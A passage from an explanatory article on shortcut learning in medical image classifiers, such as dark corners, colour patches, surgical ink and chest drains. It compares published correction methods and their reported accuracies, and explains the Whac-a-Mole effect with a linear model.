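| Blurred corners | Corners filled in | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The network trained on clean images classified almost every lesion with a large dark corner as melanoma. It can't have learned to associate dark corners with melanoma during training, because its training images had none. Pewton and colleagues note that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so the network had probably learned to treat dark areas as a sign of melanoma, including the corners.

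Training on blurred corners cut the false alarms from about 419 to 85, but it raised the number of missed melanomas from about 4 to 258. A different threshold could reduce the missed melanomas by allowing more false alarms, but it couldn't make the model much better, because retraining raised the AUC only from 0.58 to 0.63. Filling in the corners improved the original network more than retraining did.

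The filled-in images also work as a rough paired test. Filling in the corners lowered the scores of the network trained on clean images, which then flagged fewer lesions of both kinds, but raised the scores of the network trained on blurred corners. Large corners had therefore gone from counting towards melanoma to counting against it, which is over-correction. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the filled-in area isn't real skin, but a second filling method changed the scores in the same directions.

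The cause is unclear, since the pasted corners were balanced across the diagnoses. If every training image had corners, as the description of the training sets suggests, nothing in training constrained the difference in score between an image with corners and one without. Pasting corners onto half of the images in each diagnosis would have been safer.

The change was smaller over all the test images. Sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.73, specificity rose from 0.23 to 0.49, and accuracy rose from 57% to 61%. Accuracy on validation images, prepared in the same way as each network's training images, barely changed (82% before, 81% after). But both networks were only 58% accurate on test images whose dark areas covered less than 1% of the picture. Most of the drop from 82% must therefore have another cause that more pasted corners would not fix, perhaps a different mix of cameras and clinics.

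Pasting worked better in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025). SemanticLens labels a network's neurons, the units that each compute one feature, by matching the images that activate each neuron most strongly to descriptions in words. In a melanoma classifier, it found neurons that responded to rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Blue plasters and red skin counted strongly against melanoma, while rulers counted slightly towards it.

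Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they pruned the network by switching off the 40 of 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer that they had linked to these features. In the other, they retrained the network, removing training images that contained the features and pasting handmade versions onto the remaining images at random. Both corrections slightly raised accuracy on clean test images. For melanomas, it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

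They then added the features to clean test images, pasting in rulers and plasters cut from other test photographs and imitating red skin by blending 30% of a uniform pink into every pixel. The pruned network remained highly sensitive to the features. The pink tint, for example, still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three features. Pruning probably fell short because neurons outside the 40 also respond to the features, which can therefore still affect the output after the labelled neurons are switched off. This is a problem for any method that alters the network itself.

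Oddly, though, the tint made the network less accurate on lesions other than melanoma. Red skin counted against melanoma, so adding red should have improved accuracy on those lesions. Unlike reddened skin, the tint also covers the lesion and reduces its contrast, and the network may have reacted to that. The rulers and plasters are better evidence because they came from real photographs.

### Removing the images that contain the feature

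Some photographs in the ISIC archive show coloured patches, which are round stickers used as a colour reference. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. Patches are therefore associated with benign images, the opposite of the association with ink. A model that learns this association will miss cancers, and the counterexamples needed to correct it are melanomas with patches, which that part of the archive doesn't contain.

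Nauta and colleagues measured the danger by cutting patches out of benign images and pasting them into malignant test images. They kept the 361 images in which the patch didn't cover part of the lesion, and found that the patches significantly increased misdiagnoses.

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, tried to weaken this association by filtering the training images. Their system uses a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, to write short descriptions of what is visible. A simple classifier then makes the diagnosis from how well each description fits an image. Some descriptions, such as "orange circular marker", referred to the patches. They used those descriptions to find the training images with patches, removed those images, and refitted the classifier.

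The filter removed 83.4% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it flagged had one. Before filtering, pasting a patch into a correctly classified malignant image changed the classifier's answer to benign 74.9% of the time. After filtering, it did so 59.9% of the time, a relative fall of a fifth.

The training rule from the previous section helps to explain why. If the filter did equally well on the images that Nauta's group counted, about 1,490 benign images with patches would remain, and still no malignant ones. Training would push the model less strongly towards linking patches with "benign", but there would be no malignant images with patches to counter that link.

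The formula for the shift in log-odds gives the same answer. No malignant image has a patch, so the ideal shift for an image with a patch is minus infinity both before and after filtering. In practice the weight stays finite because training stops or the method penalises large weights. Filtering has a larger effect on images without a patch, whose shift towards "malignant" falls from 0.63 to about 0.14.

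Pasting patches onto 46% of the malignant images (about 1,165) would set both shifts to zero, provided that the network responds to pasted patches as it does to real ones. It would keep every training image, whereas the filter would discard about 7,800.

A perfect filter might not have solved the problem either. The clean training set in the dark-corner study was, in effect, perfectly filtered, yet the network still classified nearly every image with a large dark corner as melanoma. Without any examples of a feature, training doesn't determine how the network responds to it. This may be why retraining worked better with SemanticLens, where the developers filtered the images and then pasted the features back onto images of both diagnoses. The comparison is loose, since the networks and the measurements differed, and Xiang and colleagues refitted only the final classifier.

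Nauta and colleagues kept the benign images and used a second network to paint skin over the patches. They enlarged the painted area because leftover pixels at the edge could cause the network to restore the patch. They report that a classifier retrained on these images is unbiased. However, only benign images contain painted areas, so traces of the painting could become a new sign of a benign lesion, the same risk as with erased ink.

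### Generating counterexamples

When an archive contains no melanomas with patches, an image generator can create them. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator that works from written descriptions, to edit chest X-rays. Their version can remove the medical devices from an X-ray, or remove the disease and keep the devices. They edited X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, where fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) often appears with tubes and wires, and added the results to a classifier's training data.

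Accuracy on the same held-out X-rays rose from 80% to 88% for pleural effusion and from 87% to 90% for an enlarged heart. This gain is useful, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies less on devices, because devices still accompany disease in the test X-rays. Kumar and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for patients with and without devices, which would have shown whether the gain came from the right groups.

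Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, measured the groups separately. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) Their method, CFKD, uses the classifier's own errors to decide which counterexamples to make:

1. A generator edits a training image until the classifier changes its answer.
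2. A "teacher", either a person or another network, judges whether the edit changed the real evidence for the diagnosis.
3. If it did, the edited image joins the training set with the new label. If it didn't, the image keeps its old label and becomes a counterexample.
4. The developers retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

The generator might change the mole classifier's answer from "benign" to "melanoma" by drawing ink on the skin. The teacher would see that the mole hadn't changed, and the training set would gain a benign mole with ink.

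When a classifier-guided generator has to remove a disease, it may change a pacemaker instead, because the classifier associates the two. *PRISM* treats this as a fault, but in CFKD it is useful because it reveals the wrong association and supplies a counterexample.

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets. For the first four in the table, they used 1,000 images and the same strong association between the feature and the label. They report the average of the four groups' accuracies. A classifier that follows only the misleading feature gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50%.

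| Task, and the misleading feature | Origin of the association | Before | Group DRO | Best rival | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; its background | Planted | 51.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling face; copyright tag | Planted | 51.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; sex | Real, strengthened by selection | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | Real, strengthened by selection | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
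| Stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | Real | 65.9% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD ranked first on four datasets and second on the tissue images. It also worked on planted associations when the training data contained no counterexamples, as with the coloured patches. Reweighting can't help there because there are no counterexamples to weight more heavily.

The comparison with other methods is less fair than it looks. The other methods received perfect group labels, which CFKD didn't need, and Bender and colleagues say this put CFKD at a disadvantage. But in most of the experiments, CFKD's teacher was a network trained on data without the artificial association, and a developer who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty one. A human teacher is more realistic and also improved the classifier, but Bender and colleagues report this only for the simple squares and with a weaker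 association. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so a hospital would need people who can answer reliably.

The choice of generator mattered just as much. On the tissue images, correction with the three alternative generators gave scores of 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%, no better than the 55.3% without correction. An average over groups can also hide poor results in some of them. An average of 78.7% over four groups, for example, could come from 95% on two and about 62% on the other two.

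### How far does a planted association stand in for a real one?

Researchers who plant an association know exactly which images have the feature, can vary its strength, and can make test images for groups that hardly exist in practice, so planting is a good way to test whether a method can work at all. CFKD improved average group accuracy by 43 and 28 points on the two planted associations, and by 6, 23 and 18 points on the other three. The tasks and starting points differ too much to attribute the difference to planting alone, but the result for the squares may not carry over to moles.

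One reason is that real dark corners differ from pasted ones. When Pewton and colleagues raised the contrast of their test images, they found patterns radiating from the edge of the lens in many of the real dark corners, probably caused by light leaking from the instrument's lamps. People can't normally see these patterns, and the pasted corners, which are black with a blurred edge, don't reproduce them. A network could learn to ignore the pasted corners and still respond to the real ones, and tests that use pasted features can't detect this.

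Real features may also be related to the disease, while pasted ones, such as stickers added at random, usually aren't. Ovarian follicles grow as they develop, so size is a partly valid sign of their stage, even though the stage is defined by the layers of cells around the egg. In the follicle dataset, 82% of the images fit the rule that small follicles are at the early stage and large ones at the later stage. Drains are related to the disease because they are used to treat it. Rueckel and colleagues warn that after a drain goes in, a lung may still be collapsed too slightly to see on the X-ray, so some of their "disease-free" patients with drains may have had the disease.

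Despite these differences, the experiments all showed the clearest reductions when the training set contained the feature with both diagnoses, whether the images were real, pasted or generated. Filtering the feature out helped less. The results conflict on whether balance is enough, since the network over-corrected even though the dark corners were balanced. Until someone explains that result, a developer who pastes features onto training images should check sensitivity and specificity separately on real images with the feature.

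None of these experiments tested surgical ink. The most direct test would be to retrain a mole classifier on marked benign moles and then score the 130 lesions that Winkler's group photographed with and without ink. The ink in those photographs is real, and each pair shows the same lesion.

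## Must the whole model be retrained?

Developers often don't need to retrain the whole model, because a network that gives too much weight to ink may still have learned good features for telling melanomas from moles. They can instead refit the final step, add a penalty during extra training, edit individual layers, or adjust the probability after the model has produced it. These corrections need different labels and different degrees of access to the model, and each leaves something uncorrected. Researchers have tried one of them on the 130 lesions that Winkler's group photographed with and without ink.

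### Refitting the final step

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining. It has six steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the images, without balancing them. (A company with a faulty model has already done this.)
2. Freeze the layers that compute the features, and discard the final weights.
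3. Take images that the network hasn't trained on, and subsample them so that the four groups are the same size.
4. Run these images through the frozen layers and record their features.
5. Fit new final weights that predict the diagnosis from the features, with a penalty on the total size of the weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random selections and average the weights.

The penalty matters because the image network produces 2,048 features, while the balanced set may contain only a few hundred images. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and its strength is the only setting that needs tuning. Refitting on the original training images works less well, probably because the network already fits them too closely. In the ink example, the company would therefore have to keep its 90 marked benign lesions out of the original training.

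The method works only if the frozen features contain enough information about the disease. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on birds with mixed backgrounds but 94% on birds against plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored almost the same on the plain grey images. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its final score.

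The table gives worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks.

| Task, and the misleading feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Final step refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair; sex | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another; words such as "never" | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments; mention of a social group | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

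In 2022, these results were close to the best available, and refitting took far less computing. On the bird images, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the average is weighted to match the training data, where the background usually indicates the right answer.

The same paper shows where refitting falls short. On images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, an ordinary network followed the shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting the final step on images stripped of their texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting the final step changes only how much each feature counts, so it can't add a feature that the network never learned.

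### Does refitting work on skin lesions?

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on images from the ISIC archive, where coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group, then retrained the last layer on 240 images, 60 from each group.

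| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but much of this gain seems equivalent to a change of threshold. Malignant lesions made up 12% of the training images and half of the refitting set, so the refit would have raised the malignancy scores even if no image had a patch. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the calculation for chest drains, the distance between the average malignant and benign scores is Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity). For lesions without patches, this distance was 1.95 standard deviations before the refit and 1.84 after. The refitted model separated these lesions no better, and lowering the old model's threshold would have had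 much the same effect on them.

Before the refit, the network caught about 65% of malignant lesions with or without pasted patches, so the patches seemed to do no harm. Oddly, after the refit it was more accurate with a patch than without one for both diagnoses. The new weights may distinguish real patches, which are all on benign lesions, from pasted ones, which are all on malignant lesions. This is only a suspicion, because the groups with and without patches also contain different lesions, but it is a reason to distrust the 98.6%.

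Le and colleagues also examined individual features. The refit set 96% of the final weights to zero, including weights on features that responded mainly to patches. But some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The final step can change such a feature's weight, but it can't separate the two responses. This evidence comes from heat maps, which the researchers warn may be inaccurate.

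A network may also lose useful information before its last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore chose the most useful features from every layer and fitted a new final step to them. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.3% with ordinary last-layer retraining to 69.7%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% for hair colour and fell from 92.8% to 90.9% for birds. Most of the features selected for HAM10000 came from the later layers, so the early layers probably added little.

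### Training against an ink detector

If the features themselves mix ink with the lesion, developers can try to train the ink out of them. In adversarial removal, a second, much smaller network receives the main network's features and learns to predict whether the image contains ink. The algorithm trains this detector to make its error as small as possible. At the same time, it adjusts the main network to minimise

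diagnosis error − *μ* × ink-detection error

where *μ* sets the strength of the correction. The main network is thus trained to produce features that are good for diagnosis but bad for detecting ink. Zhao's coding agent used a penalty of this kind for chest drains.

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested three versions on Winkler's photographs. "Learning Not to Learn" reverses the detector's training signal before it reaches the features. "Turning a Blind Eye" pushes the detector's output towards 50%, so that it favours neither answer. The third combines the two.

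They first trained their own model to associate ink with melanoma. Starting with 35,574 ISIC images, they removed those of benign lesions marked with ink and duplicated those of marked melanomas 20 times, with random alterations. They created an association with rulers in much the same way and tested it by pasting rulers onto Winkler's unmarked photographs. The table gives AUCs averaged over six runs.

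| | Ink model, plain | Ink model, marked | Ruler model, plain | Ruler model, with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best correction for ink closed about 60% of the gap between plain and marked photographs, and the best for rulers closed about three quarters, with almost no loss on plain photographs. For ink, the difference between the top two methods is smaller than the variation between runs. The AUC also doesn't measure how many false alarms remain, so a count at a fixed threshold, like the one Winkler's group reported, would have been more informative.

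*Skin Deep Unlearning* describes an earlier, less encouraging study in which Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) attached seven detectors to one model, one per artefact, and concluded that Learning Not to Learn was not ready for this problem. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that nobody tested the detectors separately, so one bad detector, or a conflict between several, could have spoiled the result. Their own results give this objection some support, because a single detector worked better overall than any pair when they tried to remove traces of the camera type. However, Learning Not to Learn, their best method for ink, lowered the AUC on four of five test sets when they used it alone against camera differences with their main network. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works for ink will work for another artefact.

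Adversarial removal also needs a label for the artefact on every training image. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei detected ink by its colour and checked the results by hand, but they labelled the rulers entirely by hand. When the artefact is strongly associated with the diagnosis, adversarial removal can also remove real evidence of cancer. If only melanomas have ink, for example, any feature that indicates melanoma also helps to predict ink, so training the network to hide ink can remove that feature too. Some methods reduce this problem by hiding ink only among lesions with the same diagnosis, but they need inked lesions with each diagnosis.

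### Penalising the response to the artefact

A model may represent ink without using it for the diagnosis, so developers can instead penalise the model for using it. One method, "Right for the Right Reasons", requires someone to outline the artefact in the training images. The algorithm calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score, and adds a penalty for any sensitivity inside the outline. Many heat maps use the same calculation, so researchers call this an explanation penalty.

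Outlines don't work for artefacts that affect the whole image, such as a change in brightness. For these, developers can look for a direction in the list of features. They fit a linear classifier that separates images with the artefact from images without it, and its weights form a list of numbers, **h**. They then continue training with

loss = diagnosis error + *λ* (**h** · ∂*z*/∂**a**)²

where **a** is the list of features, *z* is the score, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets measures how fast the score changes as the features move in the artefact's direction. The penalty is zero when the score doesn't respond.

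Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use these penalties in a repeating cycle called Reveal2Revise:

1. Reveal. Software groups images by how the model reaches its answers and picks out unusual groups, and experts decide whether the cause is an artefact.
2. Model the artefact. The developers calculate **h** from a few examples and use it to rank the other images. A person checks the top-ranked ones, and the developers recalculate **h** with the corrected labels.
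3. Revise. The developers continue training with a penalty, or leave the weights alone and subtract the artefact's direction from the features whenever the model makes a prediction.
4. Re-evaluate. They compare accuracy on images with and without the artefact.

The second step reduces the labelling work. For example, it found rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays that were missing from the existing labels.

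Pahde and colleagues tested the cycle on skin lesions, images of the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. They planted an artefact in one class of each dataset. Together, their search methods detected every artefact, including a burst of static in the electrocardiograms, but no single method detected them all. On the three image datasets, every correction improved accuracy on images with the artefact, but accuracy was sometimes still much lower with the artefact than without it. One correction subtracts the artefact's direction only when the model's features indicate that the artefact is present. After this correction, accuracy on skin lesions was 87% without the planted black circle and 60% with it. Accuracy on gut images was 97% without the planted timestamp and 92% with it, and accuracy on chest X-rays was 81% without the added brightness and 76% with it.

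Subtracting a direction can also cause what Pahde and colleagues call "collateral damage". If the direction for ink overlaps with the direction for dark pigment, subtracting one removes part of the other. A penalty can have the same problem, but further training on the diagnosis may allow the network to compensate.

### When the training set has no counterexamples

Fel, Kowal and colleagues use a similar penalty in a method called Reliance Shaping (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). They tested it on 2,066 training images of birds whose backgrounds always matched their type, so the set contained no counterexamples for reweighting or last-layer retraining to use.

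To find the direction for the background, they took 64 more birds, showed each one on land and on water, and averaged the difference in features. These 128 images had no labels for the type of bird. During training, they penalised changes in the score along that direction. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% with ordinary training to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured those changes.

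The direction has to be updated during training. If it stays fixed, the network can start to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty doesn't cover. Fel's group therefore usually recalculated it every 100 training steps. Whether the association is erased or only unused depends in part on the version of the penalty, since some versions removed the background from the features and others left it readable there.

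Half of the 128 paired images show a bird on the wrong background, so they are effectively counterexamples. The method saves the work of labelling them, but someone still has to make them. For ink, the pairs could be photographs of the same mole before and after marking, which would not require a biopsy. Winkler's group took 130 such pairs, twice as many as the bird task required, but real ink varies more than a swapped background. Fel and colleagues also report success on chest X-rays, using software to pick out the misleading features.

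### Editing the weights with ten cleaned images

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, change a layer directly. They take a photograph with an artefact and a copy with the artefact removed, and edit the layer so that the original produces the output that the cleaned copy would have produced.

Suppose that a layer multiplies its input **k** by a table of weights, *W*. If **k*** is the input from the photograph with the artefact, the edited weights are

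*W*′ = *W* + **Λ** (*C*⁻¹**k***)ᵀ

Here *C* summarises the layer's usual inputs, and **Λ** is a list of numbers chosen to bring the output for **k*** as close as possible to the cleaned one. For any other input **k**, the output changes by **Λ** times the single number **k***ᵀ*C*⁻¹**k**. That number is close to zero for inputs unlike **k***, so the edit should have little effect on them. The method estimates which layer contributes most to the error, edits it, and repeats until the error is small enough or the loss of overall accuracy reaches a set limit.

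Yang and colleagues tested this on the coloured patches, after covering the patches in ten images with clean skin from the same image. The unedited model correctly classified 87.5% of lesions with patches and 61.5% of those without, a gap of 26 points. After editing, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%, a gap of 1.5 points. Fine-tuning on ten cleaned images left a gap of 21 points.

The gap closed because accuracy on lesions with patches fell by 25 points. Both sets appear to contain only benign lesions, so the model had been getting many of the patched ones right only because of the patch, and a clinic would now see more false alarms. These two figures don't measure accuracy on melanomas with patches. The edit didn't improve the model's poor accuracy on benign lesions without patches.

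In the same study's test on everyday images with a planted pattern, subtracting a direction almost eliminated the gap between images with and without the pattern, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images of the affected class from 94% to 17%. The weight edit, using the same number of cleaned images, kept that accuracy at 94%. A small gap is therefore a poor measure of success unless the model also stays accurate on clean images.

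### Correcting the probability instead of the model

Kina and Petersen's simplest correction, prevalence calibration, doesn't require access to the model's weights. It recalibrates the model's predictions separately for images with and without the feature, as if the disease were equally common in both groups.

In the earlier example, melanomas made up 77% of the marked training images and 7.3% of the unmarked ones. Suppose the model gives a marked lesion a 90% probability of melanoma, and would give the same lesion 17.5% without ink. If we adjust both probabilities to a melanoma rate of 10%, using the earlier formula for a change in disease rate, both become 23%. This exact match depends on ink being otherwise unrelated to how the lesion looks.

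Kina and Petersen tested the method on CheXpert X-rays, which they had selected so that drains were much more common among patients with a collapsed lung. The hardest test was to tell patients with a collapsed lung but no drain from patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. The uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.23 on this test, so it usually gave the higher score to the patient without a collapsed lung. Recalibration raised the AUC to 0.73.

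But for patients whose drains matched their diagnosis, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. Kina and Petersen describe both AUCs as rising to 0.73, but their table gives 0.995 as the starting value for this group. Most of the original performance had come from the drains, and without them the detector was mediocre. On their combined measure, the harmonic mean of the two AUCs, recalibration scored 0.73 and last-layer retraining scored 0.56. The test set had only 100 X-rays, so this comparison needs repeating on a larger one.

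The method also requires a record of whether each new image contains the feature. If a nurse records an unmarked lesion as marked, recalibration lowers a model output of 50% to 3%, when it should raise it to 59%. Recalibration also treats every marked lesion alike, whether it has a small dot or a thick ring of ink.

A second version works during training, so nobody has to record the feature for new patients. It adds a penalty when the average score for a given diagnosis differs between images with and without the feature. This could over-correct for ink if doctors mark the more suspicious-looking benign moles. Those moles should score higher on average, and the model could equalise the averages only by treating ink as evidence against melanoma.

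### Which correction suits which model?

| Correction | Labels needed | Access needed | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Diagnosis and feature, on a small set covering all four groups | Features and final weights | Features that mix lesion and artefact |
| Adversarial removal | Diagnosis and feature, on every training image | All weights and the training images | Part of the artefact's effect, as in the ink test |
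| Explanation penalty | Diagnosis, plus outlines of the artefact or examples with and without it | Weights and training images | Artefacts that the outline or direction fails to capture |
| Reliance Shaping | Diagnosis on training images, plus unlabelled pairs with and without the feature | Weights and training images | Responses that the pairs don't cover |
| Weight editing | A few images and their cleaned copies | Weights, and typical inputs to each layer | Errors unrelated to the artefact |
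| Separate recalibration | Diagnosis and feature on a validation set, and the feature for each new patient | Scores only | Effects that vary from image to image |

A manufacturer with enough held-out images in all four groups should probably try last-layer retraining first, because it is quick and leaves the features unchanged. The fair way to judge the retrained model is against the old model at a new threshold, since changing the threshold alone may account for much of the gain. If ink still affects the scores after retraining, adversarial removal is the option with the most direct evidence, though that evidence covers only an association that the researchers had built in.

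A hospital that buys its software usually can't change the model's weights. It could still recalibrate the scores if it had enough ink-marked and unmarked lesions with confirmed diagnoses, and if staff reliably recorded which lesions were marked. Cropping or retaking the photograph may be easier.

Retraining the whole network makes most sense when its features contain too little information about the disease. In one of Kirichenko's tests, each image had a simple handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always indicated which vehicle was shown. Refitting the final step could not fully recover the ability to tell cars from trucks, because the network had learned too little about them. A model that relies on chest drains and has barely learned to recognise a collapsed lung has the same problem, so the whole network needs further training on X-rays where the drain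 doesn't reveal the diagnosis.

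## Why can removing one wrong association strengthen another?

A photograph of a mole can contain several misleading features. Winkler's group found that surgical ink and some scale bars can each raise a network's melanoma scores, and a model may have learned to use both. If developers correct only its response to ink, the model can start to fail on photographs it used to get right, because two errors had been cancelling each other out. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

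### City cars and country cars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks and vans. In the training images, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object beside them, such as a stop sign. Country vehicles appear on country roads and beside cows or horses at the same rates. Background and object are independent within each type of car, so both match the car in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

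The table shows how two of the balancing methods from earlier sections performed when Li and colleagues gave them labels for one feature or both. The accuracies are calculated from the gaps they report.

| Method | Feature labels | Average, weighted as in training | Wrong background only | Wrong object only | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
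| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Correcting for either the background or the object made the network worse on images where the other was wrong. Yet accuracy rose in every case on the hardest images, where both were wrong, so a developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the new errors.

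Labels for both features helped, but subsampling with those labels lost a lot of overall accuracy. In Alavi's rebuild of the dataset, each type of car has 4,000 training images, and only about 10 of them have two features that don't match the car type. Subsampling to balance all eight groups therefore leaves about 80 images.

Some methods try to avoid the need for feature labels by training a network briefly and treating its mistakes as probable counterexamples. Li and colleagues found that the outcome depended on when this training stopped. After one pass through the data, the network mostly followed the background, so giving its mistakes extra weight reduced the background problem but made the object problem worse. After two passes, the network followed the object about as much as the background, and the same method reduced the object problem but made the background problem worse.

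The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. In ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to test images raised a standard network's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. After a correction meant to reduce the network's reliance on texture, the rise was 36 points. But the test set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so the six-point difference is three photographs.

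### Adding up the evidence

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model that adds up weighted features and reports a melanoma when the total is above zero. Suppose the weights are 2 for the lesion's appearance, 1.5 for ink and 2.5 for a ruler. Ink and rulers count towards melanoma when present and just as strongly against it when absent. The table gives the totals for four typical-looking melanomas.

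| The photograph shows | No correction | Ink neutralised | Ruler neutralised | Both neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink and ruler | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Ink only | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Ruler only | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Neither | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

A melanoma with ink but no ruler scores 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, so the model catches it. Once developers neutralise the ink, the same melanoma scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model misses it. In this model, the ruler association has more effect on the diagnoses after the correction, even though its weight is unchanged, because ink no longer makes up for a missing ruler.

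The same thing happens to benign moles, with the signs reversed. A benign mole with a ruler but no ink scores −2 − 1.5 + 2.5 = −1, which is correct. With the ink neutralised, the same mole scores 0.5, which is a false alarm, even though it never had ink beside it.

The general rule uses a margin for each combination of features:

*M* = lesion weight + uncorrected weights that favour the right diagnosis − uncorrected weights that favour the wrong one

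The model is right when *M* is above zero. Correcting a feature of weight *s* that favours the right diagnosis lowers *M* by *s*, so it creates a new error whenever *M* was above zero but no larger than *s*. In the worst combination, every uncorrected feature favours the wrong diagnosis, so correcting any of them helps. Here, neutralising the ink raises the worst total from −2 to −0.5, but the model still misses that melanoma because the total is below zero.

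The subsampling results for UrbanCars fit this rule well. If a correction completely removes the influence of the background, the model should be equally accurate on images with the wrong object whether or not the background is also wrong, and that accuracy should fall between the old values of about 86% and 28%. With subsampling on background labels, the two accuracies were 56.2% and 56.8%.

Developers can leave some features uncorrected and still have a model that classifies every combination correctly, provided the lesion's weight is greater than the sum of the uncorrected weights. In the example, neutralising the ruler alone is enough, because the lesion's weight of 2 is greater than the ink's 1.5. Neutralising the ink alone is not enough, because the ruler's weight is 2.5. The quickest way to a safe model is to correct the feature with the largest weight first, which may not be the one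 that prompted the complaint.

### What the linear model assumes

In the main version of the model, a feature's weight is ln(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the share of training images in which the feature points to the right diagnosis. Weights of 2, 1.5 and 2.5 correspond to shares of 88%, 82% and 92%.

This version assumes unlimited training data, equal numbers of melanomas and benign moles, and features that are independent of each other for a given diagnosis. It also requires developers to edit every training image so that a corrected feature appears at random. When Alavi edited only half of the images in a simulation, the corrected features kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

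Ink breaks at least one of these assumptions. In the earlier example training set, its presence added 3.4 to the log-odds and its absence subtracted only 0.35. Neutralising it would lower the log-odds for a marked melanoma by 3.4 and raise them for an unmarked one by only 0.35, so the new misses would mostly be marked melanomas. Doctors who mark a lesion may also be more likely to photograph it with a ruler. In that case the two weights would depend on each other, and correcting for ink could also change the weight on the ruler.

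### Does the rule hold for deep networks?

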